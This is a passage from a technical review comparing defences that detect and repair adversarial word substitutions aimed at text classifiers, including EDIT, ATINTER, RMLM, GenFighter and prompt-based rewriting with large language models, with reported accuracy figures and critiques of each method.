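Zhou and colleagues trained the discriminator on random misspellings and word swaps. They trained the estimator on ordinary text, minimising the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. The estimator predicts an embedding instead of an exact word because they assumed that a word of similar meaning is enough for the classifier. In one review, DISP replaced "orignal" with "imaginative", and the classifier labelled the review correctly.

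The estimator does not use the letters of the word it replaces. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", the other words give almost no clue to the missing one. DISP replaced the misspelled word with "that", and the classifier labelled the review positive. A spelling corrector would probably have recovered the word. Running one before DISP raised accuracy on attacked SST-2 sentences from 80.8% to 85.0%, but lowered accuracy on IMDB from 93.1% to 90.9%.

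Another experiment separates errors in finding the changed words from errors in replacing them. Zhou and colleagues let the discriminator choose the positions, then restored the original words there. Accuracy on attacked SST-2 sentences rose from 80.8% to 84.3%, compared with 92.3% on clean sentences. Poor replacements account for about 3.5 points of the gap, and changed words that the discriminator missed account for the other 8. The attacks in these tests were fairly mild. For each text, the researchers sampled 50 altered versions and kept one that changed the label, if any did.

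### Replacing the most influential words

TextShield has no separate model for finding perturbed words. Its corrector reuses the importance values that its detector has already calculated from the classifier's gradients. It treats word i as suspect if

R_i > β(R_max − R_min) + R_min

R_i is the word's importance for the current label, R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest values in the text, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If the values run from 0.1 to 0.9 and β is 0.4, every word above 0.42 is suspect. The corrector replaces each suspect word with its most frequent synonym, much as FGWS does with rare words. It doesn't check how the replacement affects the label.

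Shen and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.4. Under the formula, β = 0 selects every word except the least important, and β = 1 selects none. Their appendix describes these extremes the wrong way round, with only the top word suspect at β = 0 and every word at β = 1. Their results agree with the formula, since accuracy falls most when β is large and the corrector changes too little.

With BERT as the victim classifier, TextShield raised accuracy on 1,000 texts attacked by TextFooler from 45.5% to 89.5% on AG News and from 28.0% to 86.5% on IMDB. These figures cover the detector and corrector together. Shen and colleagues also tested cruder ways of choosing which words to replace. Choosing nouns and verbs instead of the most important words lowered accuracy by about 6 to 7 points, and choosing rare words lowered it by about 7 to 11. Importance values therefore work better, but a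 corrector that chooses words by part of speech alone keeps most of the improvement.

### EDIT's search

EDIT puts much more work into both decisions. Its locator is a separate classifier that judges every word in a flagged text by six features:

- the importance of the word and its immediate neighbours, calculated from attention weights and their gradients
- the drop in the classifier's confidence when EDIT masks the word
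- whether removing the word changes the label
- how often the word occurs in clean training text
- whether the word causes a grammatical error
- the weight that a simple logistic regression, trained on clean text, gives the word

Sabir and colleagues trained the locator on 1,000 adversarial texts from BAE, DeepWordBug and PWWS. They also describe a simpler rule that averages a word's importance and rarity and compares the result with a threshold, but they don't make clear how this rule fits with the trained locator.

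The replacement search then proceeds as follows:

1. EDIT sorts the suspected words, starting with the one the locator is surest about.
2. It collects ten candidates from each of three sources: WordNet for synonyms, the GloVe word embedding for words of related meaning, and BERT for words that suit the context.
3. It tries each candidate in the text, runs a copy of the victim classifier and calculates a score.
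4. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, provided that this candidate lowers confidence in the current label or changes the label.
5. It runs the detector on the new text. If the detector now judges the text clean and the label has changed, the search stops.
6. Otherwise, it moves on to the next suspected word. It can go through the list several times.
7. If it finds no useful replacement or runs out of attempts, it alerts a human analyst.

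The score has four parts:

score(s) = [f(X)_y − f(X_s)_y] + sim(X, X_s) + sim(w, s) + freq(s)

X is the flagged text, y is its current label, w is the suspected word, s is the candidate, and X_s is the text with s in place of w. The first part is the drop in confidence in the current label. The second measures how similar the new text is to the flagged text, and the third measures how similar the candidate is to the suspected word. The last is the candidate's frequency in the training data.

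EDIT in effect runs an attack much like TextFooler on the adversarial text, with the false label as its target.

An invented example shows the procedure at work. Suppose a reviewer writes "A moving film with a clever script", and an attacker turns this into "A budging film with a crafty script", which the classifier labels negative with 72% confidence. The locator suspects "crafty" and then "film", which the attacker never touched, and it misses "budging". For "crafty", three of the candidates might score like this (all numbers are invented):

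| Candidate | Fall in confidence | Text similarity | Word similarity | Frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sly | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| skilful | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| clever | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.59 |

EDIT chooses "clever", which lowers confidence in the negative label to 38% and changes the label to positive. Suppose the detector still flags the sentence. EDIT then replaces "film" with "movie", which lowers that confidence by another 6 points. The detector no longer flags the sentence, so the search ends with "A budging movie with a clever script". The label is correct, but EDIT has left the perturbed word "budging" in place and replaced "film", which was never perturbed.

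The search is slow. Sabir and colleagues report an average of 6.94 seconds per text for detection and transformation together, and up to 26 seconds for some IMDB reviews. TextShield takes less than a tenth of a second, though on a different graphics processor. Sabir and colleagues therefore suggest using the full procedure for work that can wait, and only detection, with an alert, for urgent work.

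### What EDIT's locator misses

The locator's balanced accuracy is between 68.2% and 75.7%, depending on the dataset and classifier. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the perturbed words that the locator flags and the untouched words that it leaves alone. Guessing at random would give 50%. The locator missed between 32% and 47% of perturbed words and flagged between 13% and 26% of untouched ones. (Sabir and colleagues also report a median recall of 70%, but this again averages over both kinds of word. The locator found between 53% and 68% of the perturbed ones.)

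The false alarms add up in long texts. In an IMDB review of median length, TextFooler changes roughly 10 words. At the error rates for IMDB with BERT, the locator would find about 6 of those 10 and also flag about 40 unchanged words. With 30 candidate replacements for each flagged word, one pass through the list could take nearly 1,400 classifier runs.

The locator does worst on the attacks that are also hardest to detect. Its median accuracy is above 71% on TextFooler and TextBugger, 62.9% on BAE and 56.1% on adjusted TextFooler. Changed words can also be harder to find when there are more of them. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) ranks the words in Yelp reviews by importance and measures what share of the changed words rank in the top 20. With rankings based on attention alone, this share fell sharply once an attacker had changed more than six words, and it was below 40% for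 the most heavily altered reviews. It did not fall sharply with rankings based on gradients. EDIT multiplies attention by gradients, which may partly protect it from this drop.

### How often EDIT restores the label

The final results are surprisingly good given such a locator. EDIT's median transformation accuracy averages 88.6% across attacks, ranging from 85.0% for BAE to 95.9% for DeepWordBug. (The figure of about 91% given earlier is the overall median.) By dataset, the median is 96.7% on Yelp, 96.2% on IMDB and 80.5% on AG News.

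The Yelp and IMDB figures are less impressive than they look because those datasets have only two labels. Every adversarial text in the test had already fooled the classifier, so when the detector catches one, the true label must be the one the classifier didn't choose. A system that reversed the label of every flagged text would score 100% on this measure without replacing any words. But it would do very badly on clean texts flagged by mistake, where EDIT still returns the true label about 69% of the time. AG News is a harder test of the search because it has four labels. Picking one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time, while EDIT is right 80.5% of the time.

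The stopping rule has the same weakness. It only requires the label to change, so on AG News a text can move from one wrong label to another and count as repaired. The alert rarely catches this. Sabir and colleagues ran EDIT on 500 TextFooler texts from each of two datasets, with BERT as the classifier. EDIT labelled 95.4% correctly on IMDB and 90.0% on AG News. It raised no alerts on IMDB and alerted on only 0.8% of the AG News texts. At least 23 wrong answers on IMDB and 46 on AG News therefore raised no alert, some of them because the detector had missed the attack and the search never began. Sabir and colleagues present having few alerts as a light workload for analysts, but it also means that analysts hardly ever see the system's mistakes.

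It is unclear whether the score needs all four parts. Sabir and colleagues compared the full score with each part alone on 160 adversarial texts, 20 for each combination of dataset (IMDB or AG News), model (BERT or RoBERTa) and attack (TextFooler or PWWS).

| Score used | Labels recovered | Texts out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 80.0% | 128 |
| Fall in confidence only | 79.4% | 127 |
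| Frequency only | 78.1% | 125 |
| Word similarity only | 76.2% | 122 |
| Text similarity only | 76.2% | 122 |

Sabir and colleagues conclude that combining the parts makes the method more robust. But the full score recovered the labels of just one more text than the fall in confidence alone, and six more than the weakest versions. These differences could easily be due to chance. Even a score that ignored the classifier's confidence recovered more than three quarters of the labels, which suggests that the list of candidates and the stopping rule account for most of the method's success.

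### Why a partial repair is often enough

An attack that stops at the first flip leaves the false label with only a narrow lead, and a simplified calculation shows why this helps the defence. Let M be the lead of the true label in the original text, measured in the classifier's raw scores, and let d_1 to d_n be the amounts by which the attacker's n changes reduce that lead. If the effects simply add up and the attack stops at the first flip, then

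d_1 + … + d_(n−1) ≤ M < d_1 + … + d_n

The false label's lead is the total of the changes minus M, which is at most d_n. Undoing the last change therefore removes that lead, as does undoing any other change whose effect is larger than the lead. With M = 5 and changes of 2.4, 1.5 and 1.3, the lead is only 0.2, so repairing any one of the three words restores the true label. Effects in a real classifier do not add up this neatly, but the argument explains why the true label can still be restored when a locator misses nearly half of the perturbed words. The missed words may also matter less, because EDIT's locator looks for words that support the current label.

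A defence can move text back across the classifier's decision boundary by replacing unperturbed words, without repairing the perturbed ones. In an example from Sabir and colleagues, an IMDB review still contained the garbled phrase "a stills for far lange than vitale" after conversion, but EDIT had replaced words elsewhere, such as "wondrous" with "marvellous" and "finally" with "eventually". The classifier changed its label and was 99.6% confident in the new one.

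The DISP results support the same conclusion. The discriminator found 77% of the perturbed words in SST-2 sentences but only 42% in IMDB reviews, yet DISP recovered more of the accuracy lost to the attacks on IMDB (about 86%) than on SST-2 (about 60%). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the richer context of longer texts, which helps DISP choose replacements. A long review also contains many other words that support the true label.

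### Letting altered versions vote

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, make direct use of how easily a false label gives way. Their system needs two different classifiers trained for the same task. It flags a text if they disagree on the label, or if they agree but their confidence values differ too much. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

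D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i and q_i are the two classifiers' confidence values for label i. In one example, an attack paraphrased a favourable review so that both classifiers labelled it negative, one with 97% confidence and the other with 68%. The divergence was 0.26, above the threshold of 0.11, so the system flagged the text even though the classifiers agreed on the label.

To repair a flagged text, the system generates many altered versions. It can replace up to four randomly chosen words with synonyms, replace the words that contribute most to the disagreement, or translate the text into another language and back. It discards any version it would flag, then classifies the rest and chooses the label by vote.

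A sequential test decides when the vote is clear enough. With the main settings of Dong and colleagues, six versions are enough if they all agree, and each dissenting vote cancels out between five and six votes in favour. Stricter settings need many more versions. In one example, an attack changed the headline "US city moves to stop Monkey Parking" to "States city turns to stop Monkey Parking", which changed its label from business to science and technology. With a much lower permitted error rate, the system took 627 attempts to restore the business label.

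The vote can succeed only if most altered versions get the true label. On average, 72% of versions with random synonyms and 85% of those translated into another language and back did. In two settings where TextFooler had attacked news items, only 38% and 40% of the versions with random synonyms got the true label, although Dong and colleagues state that the share exceeded half in every setting.

The table shows the percentage of adversarial texts that the system repaired, averaged over three datasets and two classifiers. The SEAs attack paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. TextBugger used only its word replacements here, not its misspellings.

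| Attack | Random synonyms | Targeted synonyms | Translation and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAs | 41.2 | 48.5 | 74.6 |
| TextBugger | 68.2 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| TextFooler | 48.6 | 50.9 | 72.7 |
| Average | 52.6 | 54.4 | 77.2 |

Dong and colleagues summarise their repair rate as about 80%, but their average of 79.4% covers only SEAs and TextBugger. Including TextFooler lowers it to 77.2%. Most of the percentages also appear to count only the texts that the detector flagged. For example, the 70.2% repair rate for SEAs attacks on one news classifier matches 92 repairs among 131 flagged texts. The attack produced 149 texts in total, so the system repaired about 62% of them.

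Spelling recovery did far worse on the same attacks. Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser repaired 35.5% of the texts, and an ordinary autocorrect program repaired 17.7%. Targeted synonyms repaired less than two percentage points more than random ones, so choosing words carefully made little difference. Translating the whole text into another language and back repaired about 23 percentage points more than targeted synonyms.

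## Can a language model rewrite the whole text instead?

Translating a text into another language and back was the most successful repair in the tests by Dong and colleagues, but it changes the wording throughout, even if no attacker has altered the text. A language model can also learn to reverse only an attacker's changes, or follow written instructions to do so. Either way, it writes a new text without a separate search for perturbed words.

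### A model trained to undo attacks

Gupta and colleagues call their rewriter ATINTER, short for Adversarial Text Interceptor and Rewriter. It is a version of T5, a language model that takes one text as input and produces another. To create training data, they ran TextFooler on the classifier's whole training set and kept every step of each attack. This gave them the original text x, a version x_1 after one change, x_2 after two, and so on up to x_k, which flips the label. The rewriter T learns to satisfy two conditions:

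T(x_i) = x, for every i from 1 to k

T(x) = x

In one of their examples, BERT gives a negative label, with 70% confidence, to a sentence that begins "an already thin story boils down to". Changing "thin" to "lean" lowers the confidence to 55%, and then changing "boils" to "boiled" turns the label positive. The attack yields three training pairs, whose inputs are the original sentence, the half-altered one and the fully altered one. The target output is always the original.

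Gupta and colleagues include half-altered sentences that the classifier still labels correctly, because each change already lowers its confidence in the true label. These sentences also matter in a live attack, where the attacker submits them to test substitutes. If the rewriter reverses the first change, the returned confidence stays the same, and the attacker can't tell that the change would have helped.

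The second condition replaces a detector. ATINTER should copy a text that contains no sign of an attack, so the decision whether to edit is part of the rewriting. The operator has no threshold to adjust and so can't trade missed attacks against harmful edits. The operator also gets no warning of an attack, except by comparing the output with the input.

Neither condition refers to the label. The rewriter learns only to reproduce the original wording, and the classifier influences it only through the words TextFooler changed.

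The table gives the percentage of live attacks that failed against a BERT classifier, using the base version of T5 with 220 million parameters.

| Attack | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, ATINTER | AG News, no defence | AG News, ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 73.0 |
| TextBugger | 31.3 | 40.5 | 47.7 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | 13.4 | 22.9 | 43.2 | 63.9 |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6 | 25.3 | 38.9 | 49.7 |
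| BAE | 33.9 | 34.2 | 84.8 | 87.3 |

Accuracy on clean text hardly changed, falling from 92.4% to 92.0% on SST-2 and from 94.9% to 94.7% on AG News. The rewriter helps most against TextFooler, the attack it was trained on, but it also helps against misspellings, which were not in its training data. It does little against BAE. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because BAE and TextFooler find their substitutes differently. On the short sentences of SST-2, about three quarters of TextFooler attacks still succeed.

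### New classifiers, new tasks and larger rewriters

Because the rewriter is separate from the classifier, an operator can put it in front of a different classifier. Gupta and colleagues trained a rewriter on attacks against BERT on SST-2, then used it without retraining to protect three other classifiers from TextFooler. The share of failed attacks rose from 5.0% to 25.1% for RoBERTa, from 2.9% to 17.8% for DistilBERT and from 4.2% to 19.0% for ALBERT. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point for each. The result for RoBERTa is slightly better than the result for BERT. The researchers suggest that the rewriter transfers because attacks on the same dataset tend to make similar changes, and because a text that fools one classifier often fools others.

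The same rewriter worked less well when moved to a new task. The table again gives the percentage of TextFooler attacks that failed. On the MNLI dataset, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | No defence | Rewriter trained on SST-2 | Rewriter trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 10.7 | 29.3 | 21.1 |
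| AG News | 18.2 | 30.8 | 73.0 |
| MNLI | 1.1 | 2.8 | 16.1 |

Rotten Tomatoes, like SST-2, consists of film reviews, and the rewriter borrowed from SST-2 did better there than one trained on the dataset's own texts. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data, since SST-2 has about 67,000 examples and Rotten Tomatoes about 10,000. On AG News, the borrowed rewriter helped less than a quarter as much as one trained on news items. On MNLI, it was almost useless. The improvement of 10.9 points that they report is an average over the three datasets, so it doesn't show these differences.

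The rewriter's size matters a good deal. Gupta and colleagues trained four versions on SST-2 and averaged the share of failed attacks across all five attack methods.

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 92.4 | 21.9 |
| 220 million | 92.0 | 29.4 |
| 770 million | 92.4 | 37.8 |
| 3 billion | 92.1 | 45.9 |

Without any defence, the same average is 20.4%, so the smallest rewriter adds only 1.5 points. After that, each roughly fourfold increase in size adds about 8 points without clearly reducing clean accuracy. The largest rewriter also raised the share of failed BAE attacks from 33.9% to 42.7%, so the base model's poor result on BAE can't be due only to a difference between the attacks. A larger model is presumably better at predicting which word belongs in a sentence. Even so, more than half of all attacks succeeded against the largest rewriter.

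Some of the training can happen without any attack. Gupta and colleagues took 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, replaced 15% of the words at random with neighbours from a word embedding, and trained the rewriter to restore the originals. This training alone doubled the share of failed TextFooler attacks on SST-2, from 4.8% to 9.6%. Adding it before the normal training raised the share from 24.0% to 26.5%.

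### Masking words and refilling the gaps

Another approach comes from image recognition, where researchers call it adversarial purification. The defence adds random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses a generative model to remove the noise. Words don't allow small amounts of noise in the way that pixels do. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, therefore hide words instead. They make ten copies of each input, mask random words in every copy and insert extra masks between words. BERT fills all the gaps, the classifier labels each copy, and the system averages the confidence values:

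confidence in label y = (1/N) Σ f(X_i)_y

N is the number of copies and X_i is a refilled copy. Every input goes through this process, which doesn't detect perturbed words but masks some of them by chance.

In live attacks on IMDB reviews, this raised BERT's accuracy against TextFooler from 20.4% to 81.5% when the attack could choose from 12 candidates per word. With 50 candidates, TextFooler's normal setting, accuracy rose from 2.8% to 51.0%. The improvement on AG News was smaller, from 32.8% to 61.5% with 12 candidates and from 19.4% to 34.9% with 50. Accuracy on clean text fell from 94.1% to 93.0% on IMDB and from 92.0% to 90.6% on AG News. Li, Song and Qiu argue that long candidate lists damage the meaning of the text, which would make the tests with 12 candidates more relevant.

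These results depend partly on retraining. In the main experiments, a single BERT model both fills the gaps and classifies the text. It was trained on both tasks with worst-case perturbations of its word embeddings. A smaller experiment on 100 IMDB reviews separates the effect of retraining from that of filling the gaps. In that experiment, the TextFooler attack had 12 candidate replacements for each word.

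| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94 | 10 |
| One refilled copy, ordinary classifier | 87 | 20 |
| Ten refilled copies, ordinary classifier | 94 | 72 |
| Ten copies, joint training | 95 | 76 |
| Ten copies, joint and adversarial training | 93 | 86 |

A single refilled copy gives little protection and lowers clean accuracy by seven points, because BERT makes mistakes when it fills the gaps. Averaging ten copies restores most of the lost accuracy and provides most of the protection. Using more than ten gave no further improvement. Li, Song and Qiu suspect that averaging more copies makes the returned confidence smoother, which lets the attacker see the small effect of each substitute. If so, part of the protection comes from random variation in the confidence values, which makes the attacker's search harder.

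The refilled texts still contain a lot of garbled wording. In one review, TextFooler had to produce phrases such as "the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless", but failed to beat the defence. The refilled copies kept most of this wording, and one changed "powerboards" to "power skateboards". The classifier still labelled the copies positive with around 80% confidence.

Gietz and Kalita (2024) developed random masking and refilling further in *MaskPure* and report success against misspellings as well as word substitutions. Their method also offers certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the label. Masking and refilling resembles the process used by a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found only three text-classifier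 defences that use this kind of denoising.

*DiffuseDef* (2024) applies diffusion inside the classifier. It makes several copies of the hidden state, the numbers that represent the text internally, and adds random noise to each. It then removes the noise in steps, averages the results and passes the average to the final classification layer. The method needs adversarial training first and doesn't produce rewritten text.

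### Corrupting the text before rebuilding it

A model that has learned only to fill gaps may leave an attacker's synonym in place if no mask happens to cover it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RMLM*, address this by training BERT to reverse synonym substitutions as well. Their system works in four steps:

1. It selects about 25% of the words at random. It replaces half of these with synonyms from WordNet, 20% with a mask, 10% with an "unknown" marker and 10% with random words, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged.
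2. A BERT model trained on such corrupted texts rebuilds the input. It draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities, so that likely words come up more often, and produces two versions.
3. The classifier labels both versions. If the labels differ, the system treats the input as adversarial and filters it out.
4. Otherwise, it returns the result for the version with the lower entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the confidence values. Low entropy means that the classifier strongly favours one label.

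The system skips the comparison in step 3 if the classifier is too unsure about either version, because the two versions of an ambiguous clean text can also get different labels.

The attacker sees confidence values only for a rebuilt version of the submitted text. These values vary at random between queries, so it is hard to tell which word matters. For TextFooler attacks against BERT on IMDB, the average number of queries per attack rose from 412 to 1,036, and the share of changed words rose from 20% to 41%.

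Accuracy under a live TextFooler attack rose from 1.8% to 54.7% on IMDB, from 39.0% to 81.0% on AG News and from 21.8% to 52.6% on SST-2. Clean accuracy fell by about 0.3 points on IMDB and AG News, and from 91.0% to 87.9% on SST-2. Wang, Liu and colleagues advise against relying on the method for very short texts when training data is scarce.

They also train the rebuilding model and the classifier together, which makes the classifier itself more robust. Their IMDB results show how much of the protection comes from this joint training. BERT-Attack, like BAE, takes its substitutes from BERT.

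| Version | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Corrupting and rebuilding, classifier unchanged | 88.7 | 39.7 | 2.9 |
| Retrained classifier, no rewriting | 92.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Full RMLM | 92.3 | 54.7 | 32.5 |

Rewriting adds about 21 points against TextFooler on top of retraining. It adds nothing against BERT-Attack, and an operator who can't retrain the classifier would get almost no protection from rewriting.

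The label comparison in step 3 is also a weak detector on short texts. On SST-2, it flagged 5.9% of adversarial sentences and 2.9% of clean ones. Applying it to every input, regardless of the classifier's confidence, raised these figures to 29.8% and 11.9%.

### Paraphrasing until the text looks ordinary

*GenFighter* (Islam, Serra and Jajodia, 2024) uses the classifier's training data to determine how much rewriting a text needs. Like RDE, the detector of Yoo and colleagues, it scores a text by how well its final-layer representation fits the distribution of the training texts, which GenFighter models as a mixture of several Gaussians.

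GenFighter's published algorithm paraphrases every input, although Islam and colleagues describe the method as transforming only texts it identifies as outside the training distribution. A T5 model paraphrases the input several times, and the system scores the paraphrases together with the original and keeps the K texts that fit the distribution best. It stops if all K scores reach a threshold. Otherwise it paraphrases those K texts and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of rounds. In practice, this is close to always-on rewriting. Even a clean text goes through one round of paraphrasing, although the original may survive among the K texts.

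The classifier labels the K texts, and the system combines the results using these weights:

w_i = (s_i − s_min) / Σ (s_j − s_min)

Here s_i is the score of text i and s_min is the lowest score among the K texts. The text that fits worst always gets a weight of 0, so it doesn't affect the label. For example, scores of −10, −12 and −20 give weights of 0.56, 0.44 and 0.

Islam and colleagues also retrained the classifier on paraphrases of its training texts. They compared GenFighter with RMLM in live attacks on BERT. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

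| Dataset | No defence | RMLM | GenFighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.1 / 8.8 / 15.3 | 90.8 / 44.0 / 23.1 | 91.1 / 61.8 / 44.0 |
| AG News | 94.6 / 46.7 / 46.8 | 93.8 / 77.1 / 41.8 | 94.4 / 77.5 / 66.6 |
| SST-2 | 91.7 / 26.3 / 14.3 | 85.9 / 52.1 / 14.2 | 91.2 / 56.1 / 25.8 |

GenFighter matched or beat RMLM in every comparison and lost at most one point of clean accuracy. The selection and averaging again seem to matter more than the rewriting. With RoBERTa on AG News, the undefended classifier had 49.6% accuracy against TextFooler. Adding only the T5 paraphraser lowered this to 45.4%, while the full system raised it to 79.7%.

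### Asking a large language model

Large language models can rewrite text without special training. The operator describes the task in a prompt and sends the rewritten text to the classifier. These defences differ mostly in the instructions in the prompt and how much the prompt reveals.

In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to repair IMDB reviews and AG News items that TextFooler had altered. They prompted the model to act as a teacher grading a quiz. They gave it the altered text, the wrong label and the correct label, and asked for a sentence with the same meaning that the classifier would label correctly. When the classifier was BERT and the attack used 50 candidate replacements per word, the repairs raised accuracy from 19.4% to 81.3% on AG News and from 2.8% to 73.5% on IMDB.

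A deployed system doesn't know the correct label. Moraffah and colleagues tried two other prompts on AG News. One left out the instruction to correct the label and reached 78%, which they take to mean that the method works nearly as well when the true label is unknown. The other, the only prompt that certainly contained no label, asked just for a paraphrase and reached 52.7%.

Their comparison with random masking also gives GPT-3.5 an advantage, because they rewrote stored adversarial texts, whereas the figures they quote from Li, Song and Qiu come from live attacks. The difference between 81.3% and 34.9% on AG News therefore reflects an easier test as well as a different method. For clean text, they report the classifier's accuracy only on the original text, not after GPT-3.5 has rewritten it.

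As with the earlier word-by-word repairs, the classifier can assign the correct label even if the rewrite doesn't restore the original text. In the news item about the "hoax battalion leiter", GPT-3.5 rearranged the sentence but kept that phrase. The classifier then labeled the item science and technology again, with 98.4% confidence.

Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, state ATINTER's two conditions in the prompt for a system called LLAMOS. The model must leave natural sentences unchanged and modify adversarial ones so that they receive the correct label. The prompt describes the classification task but doesn't give the answer. Further instructions are to change as few characters as possible, correct spelling errors and remove redundant symbols.

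The classifiers in these tests were large language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The attack, PromptAttack, asks a language model to alter a sentence so that its meaning stays the same but the classifier labels it differently. On SST-2 with GPT-3.5, LLAMOS lowered the attack success rate from 56.0% to 23.8%. Against a stronger version of the attack, which includes worked examples in its prompt, the rate fell from 75.2% to 48.9%. Averaged over six tasks, the reduction was about 29 percentage points for both versions. Lin and colleagues report that Llama 2 without rewriting has 92.2% accuracy on clean SST-2 text.

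LLAMOS had trouble with some very simple changes. One attack appends at most two stray characters to a sentence. Even with LLAMOS in place, the stronger version of this attack reduced accuracy on SST-2 to 66.4%, compared with 97.7% for clean text without the defence. Lin and colleagues responded by using a second prompt to point out the leftover characters and ask the model to try again.

Results are harder to interpret when the prompt describes the classification task. To write a sentence that will receive the correct label, the rewriting model first has to work out that label. Part of the success may therefore come from the model's ability to classify the text, and an operator could perhaps have asked it for the label directly.

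Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, avoid this problem, because their prompts never mention the classification task. GPT-4o rewrites each text in three ways:

- It paraphrases the text in a neutral tone, removing any distinctive style and complicated sentence structure.
- It summarises the text, keeping only the main idea and the important details.
- It translates the text into another language and back.

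The classifier labels all three versions, and the system takes the majority label. In a tie, it can use the label of the summary, which was the most effective of the three against attacks. To avoid sending every text to a commercial service, Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite 10,000 sentences from the internet and trained three small GPT-2 models to imitate its rewrites.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, using BERT for SST-2 and RoBERTa for AG News. (One caption in the paper assigns the SST-2 figures to AG News, but the appendix shows where they belong.)

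| Attack | SST-2, no defence | GPT-4o | GPT-2 | AG News, no defence | GPT-4o | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 92.1 | 88.8 | 94.6 | 92.4 | 88.8 |
| DeepWordBug | 15.5 | 89.5 | 85.9 | 32.9 | 87.4 | 78.3 |
| PWWS | 12.3 | 82.0 | 76.5 | 41.5 | 90.3 | 86.3 |
| TextBugger | 27.4 | 88.8 | 80.1 | 43.0 | 88.1 | 84.1 |
| TextFooler | 4.7 | 79.1 | 74.0 | 17.3 | 86.3 | 82.0 |

These are the best results for a prompt that reveals neither the label nor the task, although they too come from stored texts. Jiang and colleagues stress that rewriting improved clean accuracy on SST-2, but all the percentages correspond to samples of 277 texts. The improvement is therefore one more sentence classified correctly, and the loss on AG News is six fewer news items.

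They also tested ATINTER on the same texts, where it reached only 24.2% on SST-2 and 74.4% on AG News against TextFooler, well below even the GPT-2 models. One likely reason is that ATINTER learns to copy most of its input and can easily leave perturbed words in place, while a paraphrase or summary changes the wording throughout. The same difference also affects accuracy on clean text, where ATINTER lost 0.7 points on each dataset and the GPT-2 models lost 2.9 on SST-2 and 5.8 on AG News.

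*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reintroduces detection. It prompts DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning, to examine a text's characters, words, structure and meaning in turn. The model then labels the text as adversarial or not, produces a cleaned version and explains its changes.

Guan and colleagues tested the system on GPT-3.5 with PromptAttack. On SST-2, the attack success rate fell from 56.0% to 40.9%, and from 75.2% to 48.6% against the stronger version of the attack. LLAMOS did much better against the weaker version and about equally well against the stronger one, so the step-by-step analysis did not clearly improve protection. On IMDB, the rate fell only from 38.7% to 30.1%. Guan and colleagues report no accuracy for clean text, so it is unclear how often the model needlessly changes sentences that no one has attacked.

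The main appeal of this method is that the model explains its changes. Two people rated 40 explanations, and in 72.5% of cases at least one said they would trust the system on similar texts. Without the reasoning step, the figure was 42.5%. All 40 came from successful defences, so the ratings don't show whether an explanation helps a reader notice a mistake. In one example, the model changed "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie" and explained that "hate" contradicted the positive tone of the review. That explanation would sound just as reasonable if the reviewer, rather than an attacker, had written "hate".

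## Does the transformed text still say what the writer meant?

A defence can try to recover the original wording, preserve the meaning, or only get the classifier to predict the true label. It can achieve one of these goals without the others, though papers often treat them as the same goal.

One news item in the tests by Moraffah and colleagues reported that US consumer prices had fallen because a sharp rise in energy costs had reversed. TextFooler changed several words, including "reversed" to "quashed", and the classifier moved the item from business to science and technology. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the text, the classifier labelled it business again, with 99.9% confidence. However, the new version says prices fell because of "a significant increase in energy costs", the opposite of the original explanation. Moraffah and colleagues nevertheless include it among examples that they say preserve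 the original content.

Preserving the meaning doesn't guarantee the right label either. An adversarial text is supposed to have the original meaning already, so a faithful paraphrase of it may still fool the classifier. In some tasks, replacing a word with a synonym also changes the correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that separates modern English from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Only recovering the exact original wording achieves all three goals, provided that the classifier labelled the original correctly.

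How much a change in meaning matters depends on how the operator uses the transformed text. A mail filter can classify the transformed text and deliver the original message, so an inaccurate rewrite does no harm if the label is right. But if a website publishes the rewritten comment, or a company stores it in place of the original, an error like the one about energy costs becomes a false statement under the writer's name.

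### Measuring the output

Sabir and colleagues compared EDIT's output with the original text using three automatic measures. Token-level similarity, which matches words or parts of words by meaning, was around 0.6. Sentence-level similarity, which compares numerical representations of the whole text, had a median above 0.8. Fluency, measured by how well a language model predicts the text, varied widely.

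The researchers also gave GPT-4o the original, adversarial and transformed versions and asked it to rate the transformed one from 1 to 5. Scores for meaning and grammar were about 3 to 4, and fluency scores were slightly lower. Two of the researchers checked ten of the ratings by hand.

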